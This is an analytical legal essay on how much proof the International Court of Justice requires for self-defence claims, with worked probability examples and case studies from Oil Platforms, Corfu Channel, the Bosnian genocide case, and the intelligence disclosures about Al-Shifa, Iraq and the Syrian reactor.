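Judge Simma supported this view in his separate opinion (Simma, 2005) and accused his colleagues of avoiding the issue "by a sleight of hand". Both judges cited two Security Council resolutions, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which recognised the right of self-defence without mentioning an attack by a state. However, the Court had described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in Palestinian territory.

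The Court had a reason for saying no more. The Congo had asked it to rule on Uganda's use of force against the Congo, and Uganda had fought the Congolese army and captured Congolese towns as well as pursuing the ADF. The judges could decide that claim without ruling on a smaller operation aimed only at the rebels.

Under the approach that Kooijmans and Simma preferred, Uganda would not have needed evidence of a secret alliance, because the judges had already accepted that the raids took place. It would have had to show that the raids were grave enough and that its response was necessary and proportionate. Kooijmans and Simma thought that the August operations near the border might have been necessary and proportionate, but that the advance from Kisangani onwards could not have been.

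Kazini's testimony casts doubt even on the two judges' concession that Uganda's early operations, in August, might have been lawful. If Uganda began its offensive alongside rebels who were trying to overthrow Kabila, it is hard to describe the capture of Beni as a limited response to ADF raids. Neither judge discussed the testimony when explaining this concession.

The two judges also disagreed with the majority about how to describe the war. Kooijmans thought the judgment gave too little attention to the region's instability and the misconduct of everyone involved, which made the war look like a dispute about one state's wrongdoing. Simma thought the Court had been too cautious in condemning Uganda. It had called the intervention a "grave violation" of the ban on force but had not called it aggression, although the Congo had asked it to. He saw no legal reason for this restraint, since Uganda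 had invaded an area the size of Germany and controlled it for several years, directly or through Congolese warlords.

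## How strong the proof must be

In Nicaragua, Oil Platforms and Armed Activities, the judges rejected evidence of an armed attack as insufficient without saying how much would have been enough. A government that pleads self-defence therefore knows it must prove its case, but not how strong the proof has to be. Scholars have tried to infer the standard from the wording of the judgments and have reached different answers.

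### Four standards of proof

James Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, describes four standards that international courts and tribunals have applied, usually without naming them. The table gives each standard a minimum probability and shows whether evidence that makes it 75% likely that Iran fired the missile at the Sea Isle City would meet it. These minimums are assumptions, because the Court has never expressed a standard as a number.

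| Standard | What the evidence must show | Assumed minimum | Evidence at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Some indication that the claim is true | 25% | Enough |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than not | Just over 50% | Enough |
| Clear and convincing | The claim is substantially more likely true than not | 80% | Not enough |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The claim is virtually indisputable | 95% | Not enough |

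The United States would have proved that Iran fired the missile if the standard had been the balance of probabilities, but not under the clear and convincing standard, even though Iran was three times as likely to have fired it as not.

Either standard leads to mistakes. Suppose a hundred states each had evidence that made their accusation against an alleged attacker 75 per cent likely to be true. On the balance of probabilities, all of them would prove their claims, but about 25 would have blamed the wrong country. Under the clear and convincing standard, none would succeed, including the 75 or so that had named the right one. A higher standard protects states from false accusations, but it also makes it harder for states that were really attacked to prove their claims.

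The exact threshold matters too. Evidence showing an 82% probability that Iran was responsible would be clear and convincing if judges set the threshold at 80%, but not if they set it at 85%.

Judges must also decide whether to apply the standard to each fact or to the whole claim. Suppose a state shows an 80% probability that Iran fired a missile and, separately, an 80% probability that Iran aimed it at that state's ships. If the two facts are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the state would meet an 80% standard on each fact but not on the whole claim. Green points out that in Armed Activities the judges assessed the credibility of individual pieces of evidence but rarely said how strong the evidence as a whole had to be.

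*Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (Farnelli, 2022) uses the term prima facie, Latin for "at first sight", in a second sense, for evidence that the Court accepts because the other side has offered nothing against it. When Guinea sued the Congo over its treatment of a businessman, for example, the judges accepted that he was Guinean because the Congo had not challenged the evidence.

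### Why the Court has not named a standard

Neither the Court's Statute nor its rules of procedure mention the standard of proof. Farnelli explains that national legal systems do not share one either. In civil cases, English judges ask whether a fact is more probable than not, while French, Italian and German judges ask whether the evidence, rationally assessed, has convinced them. Farnelli concludes that the choice of standard belongs to the Court's general power to weigh evidence.

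Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, adds a political explanation. States must consent to the Court's jurisdiction, and a finding against a government can damage its reputation, so the judges have reason to be cautious in disputes about security. A flexible standard lets them adjust the proof they require to the interests at stake without saying so. This may explain the Court's silence, but it does not help a government decide what evidence to collect.

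In her opinion on Oil Platforms, Higgins complained that the International Court of Justice had not stated a standard of proof. She thought the only generally accepted principle was that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. A government relying on that principle knows it needs strong proof of an armed attack, but not how strong. She noted that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the commission that judged claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia had both discussed the standard in detail. In her view, the International Court of Justice should at least have chosen a standard for that case and said what it was.

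She also thought the judges had treated the evidence unevenly. They spent fifteen paragraphs on the missile, where the evidence conflicted, and one on the mine, where she thought the evidence "on any test rather weighty". They complained that there was no direct evidence of the missile's type, and she could not tell whether they were rejecting indirect evidence in principle or only finding it too weak.

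Buergenthal asked what the majority meant by "insufficient", and whether the evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt. "Preponderant" is the American term for the balance of probabilities, so evidence that made a claim 75% likely to be true would meet some of these standards but not others.

### Inferring the standard from the judgments

Green argues that the judges in Nicaragua and Oil Platforms applied the clear and convincing standard without saying so. He admits that this is an interpretation, and the passages he relies on vary in strength.

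He quotes paragraph 29 of the Nicaragua judgment, where the judges required "convincing evidence". He and Bills both take the judges to be discussing the American claim that El Salvador and other states had suffered an armed attack. But the paragraph explains Article 53, which applies when one party stays away, and it refers to the claim of the party that appears, in this case Nicaragua. The passage suggests that the judges usually expect convincing evidence, but it does not set a standard for a plea of self-defence.

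Green also cites the finding that there was "no clear evidence" of how far the United States controlled the contras, but that finding concerned an allegation against the United States, not its defence. His third example is the finding on Nicaraguan raids into Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court lacked details about those raids, so greater certainty that the listed incidents had happened would not have helped.

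Green's evidence from Oil Platforms is better. The judges called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". If highly suggestive evidence makes a claim more likely than not, they must have required more than the balance of probabilities. Green treats the phrase "balance of evidence" in paragraph 57 as an anomaly, but it does not contradict his reading. The judges used it only to say that they did not have to choose between Iran and Iraq on that basis.

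The finding on the mine does not show how high the standard was. When judges reject evidence as too weak, we learn only that it fell short of the standard, not by how much. Green says the judges clearly did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the word "conclusive" would fit that standard at least as well as his own.

In the Nicaragua case, the judges accepted on incomplete evidence the disputed claim that arms were trafficked to the Salvadoran rebels up to early 1981. This suggests that the standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, the finding concerned only the movement of weapons, and the judges might have wanted more proof before blaming a government for an armed attack.

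### Whether the standard wavered in Armed Activities

Green finds more than one standard in the 2005 judgment. When the judges examined Ugandan operations in eastern Congo, they looked for facts that the evidence had "convincingly established". They rejected Uganda's material on Congolese support for the ADF rebels because it was not "weighty and convincing". Both phrases fit the clear and convincing standard.

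He thinks the judges required weaker proof on two other questions. They found no evidence to "suggest" that Uganda was responsible for attacks by the MLC, the Congolese rebel group it supported, and he infers that suggestive evidence would have been enough. On the airborne operation at Kitona, he sees no sign that they required more than proof on the balance of probabilities.

Neither inference is secure. If a judge finds nothing to suggest that a claim is true, the claim fails under any standard, so the finding does not show that a mere suggestion would be enough. The Congo also failed to prove that Uganda took part at Kitona, and that finding is consistent with either a high or a low standard. The phrase "convincingly established" appears in the paragraph immediately after the discussion of Kitona, which makes it less likely that the judges applied a lower standard to Kitona.

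The judges' vocabulary varied. Bills lists "persuasive", "sufficient", "conclusive" and "ample credible and persuasive" among the terms they used in the same judgment. Farnelli regards such differences as different ways of describing the same standard, and points to similar variations in other cases. In a 1992 judgment on the border between El Salvador and Honduras, the judges referred at different points to a "high degree of probabilities", a "balance of probabilities" and "convincing" proof.

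If Farnelli is right, the changes of wording in Armed Activities are weak evidence that the standard changed, and a single word such as "convincing" is also weak evidence that the Court had adopted a particular standard. The judges' treatment of the evidence is a better guide. They refused to find Iran responsible for the mine even though the evidence was highly suggestive, and they accepted without full proof that the early arms traffic had occurred. Together these findings point to a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Green also places it there, but the findings leave a wide range between those limits.

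### One standard for every armed attack

Green also argues that the Court should openly adopt the clear and convincing standard and apply it whenever it decides whether an armed attack took place and who carried it out. Each state decides for itself when to use force in self-defence, and governments sometimes support claims of self-defence with spurious evidence. A known standard would make this harder, and a state that really had suffered an attack would know what it had to show.

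He rejects the balance of probabilities because a slight preponderance of evidence should not be enough to permit a war. He also rejects proof beyond reasonable doubt because a state that needs to defend itself cannot realistically wait for it.

Green argues that the standard should not vary with the dispute. Nicaragua concerned a long conflict and Oil Platforms concerned a few strikes, but in Green's view the legal question was the same in both cases, and so was the level of gravity that an attack had to reach. Higgins's principle therefore gives no reason to vary the standard, because the charge is the same.

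That answer covers only the accusation, not the response. A government may use the same proof of an attack to justify striking one radar station or occupying a province, and a mistaken occupation would do far more harm. Proportionality limits the size of the response, but it assumes that the judges already know who attacked.

Green finds some support for his standard in American practice. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a legal scholar whose research he cites, found that the United States had claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence for several of its own strikes:

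- the bombing of Libya in 1986;
- the raid on Iraq in 1993, after a plot to assassinate former President George H. W. Bush;
- the attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, after the bombing of two American embassies.

Green accepts that one state's practice cannot create a rule of customary law, but thinks it significant that the most powerful military state described its evidence in this way.

The examples show that American officials expected other governments to want strong proof. They are weaker evidence of a legal standard, because a government has every reason to call its evidence convincing whether or not the law requires it to be. They also do not show that the evidence was as strong as officials claimed. After the mining of the Samuel B. Roberts, for example, the United States claimed to have "conclusive evidence", but it did not satisfy the Court that Iran had laid the mine.

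### Fully conclusive evidence of genocide

The Court has been more explicit about genocide. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, it held that charges of "exceptional gravity" against a state require "evidence that is fully conclusive" (paragraph 209). That standard comes close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. For the separate charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide or punish those responsible, the Court required proof "at a high level of certainty".

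The standard of proof was difficult to meet in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnia proved that Serbia had strong financial, military and political links to the forces that committed genocide, but the judges held that this did not show those forces were organs of the Serbian state or acted under its direction or control. They applied the same standard in 2015 to Croatia's case against Serbia. They would infer an intention to commit genocide from a pattern of violence only if no other inference was reasonable, and Croatia's claim failed.

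The phrase "exceptional gravity" comes from the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, which concerned mines that had damaged British warships off Albania. The United Kingdom alleged that Yugoslav vessels had laid them with Albania's connivance. A witness said that two Yugoslav ships had loaded similar mines, but there was no proof that those ships had laid the minefield. The judges said that a charge of such gravity required more certainty than this evidence provided.

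An armed attack is also a grave charge, yet the judges did not use the same phrase in the three self-defence cases. Farnelli concludes that they required near-certainty for charges of exceptional gravity and clear and convincing evidence for other disputed facts. He places the self-defence cases under the lower standard but admits that they fit badly, and he finds at most a "degree of consistency in the inconsistency". According to Farnelli, Judge Kateka said in his dissent in Armed Activities that the higher standard should have applied there too.

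Bills surveys the Court's practice and studies selected cases closely. She counts six cases in which the judges required conclusive or fully conclusive evidence, or something close to it, for a grave charge. Two concerned genocide and four concerned the use of force: Corfu Channel, Nicaragua, Oil Platforms and Armed Activities. In her account, the standard in the force cases was high, but lower than in the genocide cases.

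She suggests the difference may arise because genocide is always a "serious" breach under the law of state responsibility, whereas a minor incident involving force might not be. A breach is serious if a state grossly or systematically violates one of the most fundamental rules. This explanation is incomplete because an armed attack is by definition one of the gravest uses of force.

Oil Platforms may be closer to Corfu Channel than Farnelli allows. In both cases the judges had evidence connecting a state or its ships to mines, but none connecting them to the laying of the mines that exploded, and they said the evidence was not conclusive. A government preparing a defence would be unwise to assume that clear and convincing evidence will be enough.

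A state accused of genocide is the defendant, and a high standard of proof protects it from a wrongful finding. In the three self-defence cases, by contrast, the state accused of an armed attack had brought the case. A high standard protected Iran from a false accusation, but it also made it easier for Iran to defeat the American defence. The United States had admitted the strikes, so a high standard did not help it against the accusation of unlawful force.

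### The case for a lower standard when more is at stake

Some writers would accept weaker proof when the feared harm is very great. Matthew Waxman, an American law professor, has examined the use of force against states that may have weapons of mass destruction. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes have applied economic analysis to the law on force. The argument for a lower standard can be understood as a comparison of two possible mistakes, using force against a threat that does not exist and failing to act against one that does.

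Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct. If the government strikes and the suspicion is false, it causes harm *F*. If it waits and the suspicion is true, it suffers harm *M*. For simplicity, suppose that a justified strike and a justified decision to wait cause no harm. The expected harm of striking is then (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected harm of waiting is *p* × *M*. Striking causes less expected harm when

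*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the threshold is

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a mistaken strike and mistaken inaction would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the same as the balance of probabilities. It rises if the strike would be worse and falls if inaction would be worse.

Suppose a mine has damaged a warship. The government expects another mine to kill 10 sailors if it does nothing, and a strike on the wrong country's naval base would kill 40 people. The threshold is 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%, as assumed above for clear and convincing evidence.

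Suppose that a government suspects a hostile state of preparing a nuclear attack that would kill 99,000 people. A strike on the suspected site would kill 1,000 if the suspicion was wrong. Striking would lead to fewer expected deaths than waiting if the probability that the suspicion was right exceeded 1,000 / (1,000 + 99,000), or 1%. At a probability of 75%, waiting would lead to 74,250 expected deaths and striking to 250. A rule that required 80% would still forbid the strike.

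The calculation agrees with Higgins's principle more than it first appears to. A grave accusation needs strong proof partly because a mistake can lead to force against an innocent state, and *F* includes that harm. But her principle, like any fixed standard, leaves out *M*, the harm to a victim that waits too long.

### Who estimates the feared harm

The main objection is that the government that wants to strike also estimates *M*. The number of people a mistaken strike would kill may be fairly predictable, because the target and weapons are known. But the harm of waiting depends on what an opponent might do, and a frightened or dishonest government can easily exaggerate it. The table shows how the threshold changes when a mistaken strike would kill 1,000 people.

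| Deaths the government expects if it wrongly waits | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 9,900 | About 9% |
| 99,000 | 1% |
| 9,999,000 | 0.01% |

If the government estimates the danger to be high enough, almost any suspicion will justify a strike. Exaggerating the death toll tenfold, from 9,900 to 99,000, lowers the probability needed to justify a strike from about 9% to 1%. A government whose evidence supported a probability of 5% would then believe it was entitled to attack when, on an accurate estimate, it was not.

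The simple formula also omits harms that would raise the threshold. Suppose that any strike, justified or not, carries a 10% chance of a wider war that would kill 100,000 people. That adds 10,000 expected deaths to either kind of strike, for a total of 11,000 if the strike is mistaken and 10,000 if it is justified. In the nuclear example, the threshold rises from 1% to 11%. It rises further if inspections or a blockade could remove much of the danger, because *M* should include only the harm that a strike would prevent and other measures would not.

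Two rivals could also apply the formula to each other. If each fears a devastating first strike, the formula sets a low threshold of proof for both, and when one prepares to act on its suspicions, the other can count those preparations as evidence of a coming attack. A rule that allowed both to attack on a 1% suspicion would make war more likely even if neither wanted it.

The judgments give the stakes argument little support. In Oil Platforms the judges measured the American response against the damage the United States had already suffered rather than the damage it feared, and in Armed Activities they held that "perceived security interests" do not justify force. But none of the three cases involved a threat on the scale of a nuclear attack, so the judges did not have to decide whether such a threat would change the standard.

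A more defensible version would have judges estimate both harms themselves, on evidence, and would never let the threshold fall below the balance of probabilities, however large the feared harm. The government with evidence of a 75% chance of a coming nuclear attack could then strike, but a government with evidence of a 5% chance could not. However, if the danger is as great as the second government believes, this limit would sometimes make that government wait when striking would cause less expected harm.

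## Evidence kept secret or held by the other side

A government may be unable to give the Court the evidence it needs because that evidence is in the other state's territory or files. It may also have the evidence but withhold it, usually to protect an intelligence source. The Court has a limited rule for evidence on foreign territory, but no settled way of handling evidence that a government keeps secret.

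### The Corfu Channel rule

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the Saumarez and the Volage, hit mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Three weeks later British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield at the same place. The judges never discovered who had laid it. They considered the evidence against Yugoslavia too weak, and Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have mined the strait without Albania's knowledge.

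The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* held that a state's control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof, but does affect the kind of proof the Court will accept. A victim state often cannot get direct evidence from a place that another state controls exclusively, so it may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Such evidence has special weight when a series of connected facts leads logically to a single conclusion. The inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

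The judges added that a state may have to explain what happened in its waters, and cannot avoid doing so by replying that it knows nothing.

The judges relied partly on Albania's behaviour. It had watched the strait so closely that its gunners fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. Shortly before the explosions, the acting coastal commander had received an order that look-outs must report every movement in the strait. After the British found the minefield, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once.

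The Court's experts also examined whether a look-out could have seen the minelaying. They estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area and had passed within about 500 metres of the coast. In January 1949 the experts ran a test at Saranda, the nearby Albanian port, on a moonless night with a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long. Observers at a look-out post at St George's Monastery heard the engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship up to about 1,900 metres away. The experts concluded that guards keeping a normal look-out in normal weather must have noticed the operation.

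The judges held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it had known about the mines and had not warned the ships. A lookout post had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion.

Judge Zoričić disagreed in a declaration. He noted that the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery, just beyond the distance at which the observers had lost sight of the test ship. He added that nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like then, and that look-outs who saw ships go by might not have guessed what they were doing. Krylov, in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, doubted that a court could hold one state responsible to another on such indirect evidence, because the finding affects a state's honour.

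Zoričić's point about distance is a good answer to the visibility test, but it is weaker against the evidence as a whole, because Albania's failure to protest about the mines is hard to explain if it knew nothing about them. The Court weighed the facts together in this case, which Buergenthal thought it had failed to do in Oil Platforms.

The rule offers limited help to a state pleading self-defence. The judges inferred only that Albania had known about the mines. They refused to infer collusion, the graver charge, from Albania's alliance with Yugoslavia and the British claim that no other neighbouring state had mines of that type. A state that knows of an attack from its territory and gives no warning breaks the law, but under the Nicaragua judgment this failure to warn does not amount to an armed attack.

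A victim state also may not cross the border to collect evidence. Britain swept the strait for mines on 12 and 13 November 1946, against Albania's clearly stated wishes. It argued that it had to secure the mines before the culprits removed them, and that a state may intervene abroad to obtain evidence for an international tribunal. The judges replied that only the most powerful states could use such a right. They held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but treated Albania's inaction after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance.

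In the Corfu Channel case, the Court relied on what Britain's minesweep had found, even though the sweep was illegal. The mines matched the damage to the two destroyers, which helped to establish that the ships had hit that minefield. Albania's only remedy for the sweep was the declaration that it had been illegal, so Britain lost little by collecting its evidence unlawfully. A government that used much greater force to seize evidence could hardly count on the same leniency.

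### Owada's complaint about unequal access

In his opinion on Oil Platforms, Owada called the case "highly unusual" because the two governments had such different things to prove. Iran had only to prove attacks that the United States admitted, whereas the United States had to prove acts that Iran categorically denied. If the United States failed, it would lose its counter-claim and could also be responsible for its own attacks.

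He also pointed to Iraq, which he called a "hidden third party". Iran, Iraq or both were responsible for nearly every attack on neutral shipping in the Gulf at the time, but Iraq took no part in the case, so the judges had only two of the three governments' accounts.

Owada accepted that a party must prove the facts it relies on and agreed that the United States had not done so. He wanted the judges to use their own powers to find out more, without waiting for either government to ask, but he did not seek a different burden of proof. He quoted an earlier judge, Hersch Lauterpacht, who had warned that courts should not require "unduly exacting" proof.

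The obvious precedent was Corfu Channel, where the Court had sent experts to Yugoslavia as well as Albania. Owada thought parts of the Court's reasoning in that case could apply more generally, but he acknowledged a critical difference. The mines were in Albania's own waters, whereas the incidents in the Gulf had allegedly happened in international waters, where Iran had no exclusive control.

That distinction fits the mine better than the missile. The United States said the missile came from Iranian-held territory at Fao. If so, Iran held the evidence of the launch, much as Albania had held the evidence of the minelaying. But the mines in Corfu Channel were known to have been in Albanian waters, while the parties in Oil Platforms disputed where the missile was launched. The judges could not apply a rule about Iranian-held territory until they knew that the missile had come from there.

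The judges could still have asked Iran for the logs of its forces at Fao and the records of its minelaying. Iran might have refused or handed over nothing useful. But the request would have taken the Court little effort, and the judges could have taken an evasive answer into account. That makes Owada's proposal persuasive, even though it might not have changed the result.

### What the Court can do about a missing document

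Article 49 of the Court's Statute allows the judges to ask a party to produce any document or supply any explanation, even before the hearings begin. If the party refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal. The article specifies no further consequence, and the Court cannot force a government to hand over the evidence. The Court can draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it, but Article 49 does not require it to.

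The Court can also sit in private. Under Article 46, hearings are public unless the judges decide otherwise or the parties ask them to exclude the public. A closed hearing does little to help a state hide a source from its opponent, because the opponent's lawyers still attend and Article 43 requires the Court to send each party a copy of every document the other produces.

Some national courts let judges see secret material that one party may not see. The Court has no developed procedure for this, and its composition would complicate one. A party may have appointed one of the judges, as Uganda appointed Kateka, so evidence shown only to the judges could reach someone chosen by the other side. A private hearing would not have met the United States' objection in January 1985, when it refused to show its intelligence to a court with judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

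### The naval orders Britain would not show

The Court's first important test of Article 49 also came in Corfu Channel. Albania claimed that the British warships had violated its sovereignty on the day of the explosions, because they had come to intimidate it and spy on its coastal defences. The captain of the Volage had reported that "the most was made of the opportunities to study Albanian defences at close range". His report also mentioned a set of orders known as XCU.

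The judges asked for the orders. The British agent did not produce them, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The agent said the orders covered only what the ships should do if someone fired on them from the coast.

The judges said that they could not know what was in the orders and could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". They then relied on what the ships had done. Evidence from the British officers showed that the destroyers and cruisers had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position. The judges also thought it reasonable to study the coast after two ships had blown up. By fourteen votes to two, they held that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

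The judges therefore drew no adverse inference from the refusal. They had other evidence about the voyage, but much of it came from the navy that was withholding the orders. The captain's report made the spying allegation plausible enough for the judges to ask for the orders, yet they accepted an innocent explanation of the orders that they could not check.

### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

In Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, the missing material came from the Supreme Defence Council, where Yugoslavia's political and military leaders had met during the war of 1992 to 1995. Serbia supplied Council records with passages blacked out. Its representative said that the Council had classified them as a military secret and that the government had also decided to keep them confidential for national security reasons.

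Bosnia asked the judges to obtain the full text of the documents. It also argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof to Serbia on whether it was responsible for the killings. The International Court of Justice (2007, para. 206) declined to request the documents, saying that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the public records of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the judges might draw their own conclusions, but it did not draw any.

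*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* called this reasoning worse than the failure to act. Article 49 requires the Court to note a party's refusal, he wrote, but the majority had instead noted the other party's suggestion. He thought the papers could have helped clarify the central questions of intent and responsibility. He also thought the judges should have either shifted the burden of proof or allowed Bosnia to rely more freely on inference, as the Court had allowed Britain to do in Corfu Channel.

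His comparison is strong. The Corfu Channel rule is based on one state controlling evidence that the other cannot reach, and that applies to a locked archive at least as well as to a stretch of coast. The majority answered that Bosnia had plenty of other documents, but this answer holds only if those documents could have shown the same thing. The minutes of a leadership's private meetings may reveal what it knew and ordered in a way that military records from the field do not.

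Reports published after the judgment made the refusal look worse. *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*, the History News Network's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reported that judges and lawyers at the war crimes tribunal could read the censored passages, but the tribunal had kept them out of its public records. People involved in Serbia's request for secrecy said that Serbia wanted to keep the archive from the International Court of Justice. Sakib Softić, who represented Bosnia, said in the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the Court had told his team it already had enough evidence to decide.

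Nine months after the judgment, IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) reported that an ally of the former Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had published some of the transcripts in a book, and that these extracts suggested the Court might have been wrong. A few extracts cannot show what the whole archive would have proved, particularly when the judges required fully conclusive evidence of genocide. They better support the view that the judges should have asked for the archive.

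### Why withholding evidence usually costs the claimant

The judges drew no adverse inference in either case, but keeping evidence secret can still hurt a government that pleads self-defence. Neither Britain nor Serbia had to prove the point that the missing documents concerned. Albania was alleging spying and Bosnia was alleging genocide, so the gap in the evidence hurt them. A government that pleads self-defence is accusing another state of an attack, so it has to prove that attack, and a gap in the evidence hurts its own case.

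Suppose a state's public evidence makes its accusation 60% likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 2. The state also has a secret recording of a kind ten times as likely to exist if the accusation is true as if it is false. The recording would raise the odds to 30 to 2, or about 94%. If the judges never hear it, the odds stay at 3 to 2.

The judges might instead draw an adverse inference because they think a government is half as likely to hide its evidence when its accusation is true as when it is false. The odds that the accusation is true would then fall to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The table compares these results with two standards of proof, again assuming that clear and convincing evidence means an 80% probability.

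| What the judges do | Probability | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the recording | 94% | Proved | Proved |
| Ignore the missing recording | 60% | Proved | Not proved |
| Draw an adverse inference | 43% | Not proved | Not proved |

Under the stricter standard, which is closer to what the judges seem to have required in Oil Platforms, the government loses whether or not they treat its silence as evidence against it. If the United States had clearer satellite images of Fao that it did not submit, they did not help its case, because the judges found the images they saw too unclear.

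The position changes if the accused state is withholding evidence. Suppose the public evidence again gives odds of 3 to 2, or 60%, and the judges think a guilty state is twice as likely as an innocent one to refuse to hand over its records. The refusal raises the odds to 6 to 2, or 75%, which is still short of 80%. An adverse inference may therefore not be enough unless the claimant already has strong evidence, which may be why Al-Khasawneh mentioned shifting the burden of proof as an alternative.

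How much the judges should infer from a government's refusal to produce evidence depends on the reason for it. A government has a strong motive to produce a document that would win its case, so its refusal suggests either that the document is weak or that protecting the source matters more to it than winning. Judges usually cannot tell which. They cannot give the government the benefit of the doubt, because they would then have to accept its own description of the evidence, and any government could win by claiming to have secret evidence.

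### Whether a state must publish its evidence

Most uses of force never come before the Court, so governments have to decide how much to tell other governments and the public. American and British officials have said that the law leaves this decision to them. Brian Egan, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, said in a November 2016 speech that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence of who was responsible before it takes appropriate action, though he thought political pressure might persuade it to. Jeremy Wright, the British Attorney General, likewise said in May 2018 that a state has no legal duty to disclose the information behind its attribution. Both were discussing hostile cyber operations, which are often hard to trace without revealing how an intelligence service works.

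Their position fits the text of the Charter, since Article 51 requires a state to report the measures it takes in self-defence but does not mention evidence. Many governments have asserted an attack in short letters to the Security Council and offered little to support the claim.

Other governments disagree, as Egan acknowledged. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed that states should substantiate accusations that another state has organised wrongful acts in cyberspace. The recommendation is not binding, and it does not specify whether the accuser should give its evidence to the public, to the Council or only to the accused state.

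One argument for a duty to disclose is that the report to the Council is meant to help its members decide whether to take over from the state defending itself, which they can hardly do without knowing whether there was an attack. Another is that the ban on force protects all states, so governments other than the two involved have an interest in knowing whether someone has broken it. The arguments against it are that a state under attack may have to act within hours, and that an opponent who learns how it was detected will be harder to detect next time.

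A government can also share its evidence selectively. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials gave NATO allies a classified briefing on al-Qaeda's role, and the British government published a summary that it said was not meant to be a case for a court of law. Selective sharing protects sources better than full publication and lets some outsiders question the evidence, but those outsiders are allies, who may be reluctant to disagree.

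The official position is probably right about current law. No treaty contains a general duty to publish evidence, and states do not behave as if custom had created one. But Egan and Wright were describing what a state must do before or after it acts, and that does not affect what it must prove if another state sues it.

### Sudan, Iraq and Syria

Three disclosures about suspected weapons show what can happen to such evidence once outsiders examine it. The invasion of Iraq is an example of disclosure more than of self-defence, because the American and British governments justified it mainly by earlier Security Council resolutions.

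| | Al-Shifa factory, Sudan | Iraq's alleged weapons | Syrian reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of force** | 20 August 1998 | From 20 March 2003 | 6 September 2007 |
| **Main disclosure** | In the days after the strike | Six weeks before the invasion | Seven and a half months after the strike |
| **Evidence shown** | An account of one soil sample and alleged links to Osama bin Laden | Recordings, satellite images, drawings and informants' reports | Photographs from inside and outside the building |
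| **How it held up** | Nobody independent confirmed it | Its central claims were wrong | International inspectors largely confirmed it |

The United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. It reported the strike to the Security Council as self-defence. Officials said that an agent had collected soil near the factory and that a laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, in it. They also said at first that the factory made no commercial medicines, which was false.

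Sudan asked the Council to send investigators, and the United States opposed this. The factory's owner hired an American chemist, who tested samples from the site and found no trace of EMPTA. The owner had an interest in the result, and the samples were taken after the strike, so they could not disprove the original finding. But the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the intelligence, although senior officials still defended it. The owner also sued, and American courts dismissed his case without deciding whether the accusation was true.

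Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, presented much more evidence about Iraq to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite images and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. International inspectors were working in Iraq at the time, and on 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no biological weapons programme left.

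The intelligence about the laboratories is an example of the judges' warning that many reports can have one origin. Powell referred to four human sources, but an American commission concluded in 2005 that almost all the intelligence came from one man, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. The Council could not have discovered this from Powell's presentation, because he did not identify his sources.

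Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, and did not admit it until March 2018. American officials made their evidence about the building public on 24 April 2008, in briefings to Congress and journalists. They showed photographs of its interior and compared the building with a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. They said they had kept the evidence secret because publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating. They were confident that the building was a reactor, but admitted having little physical evidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

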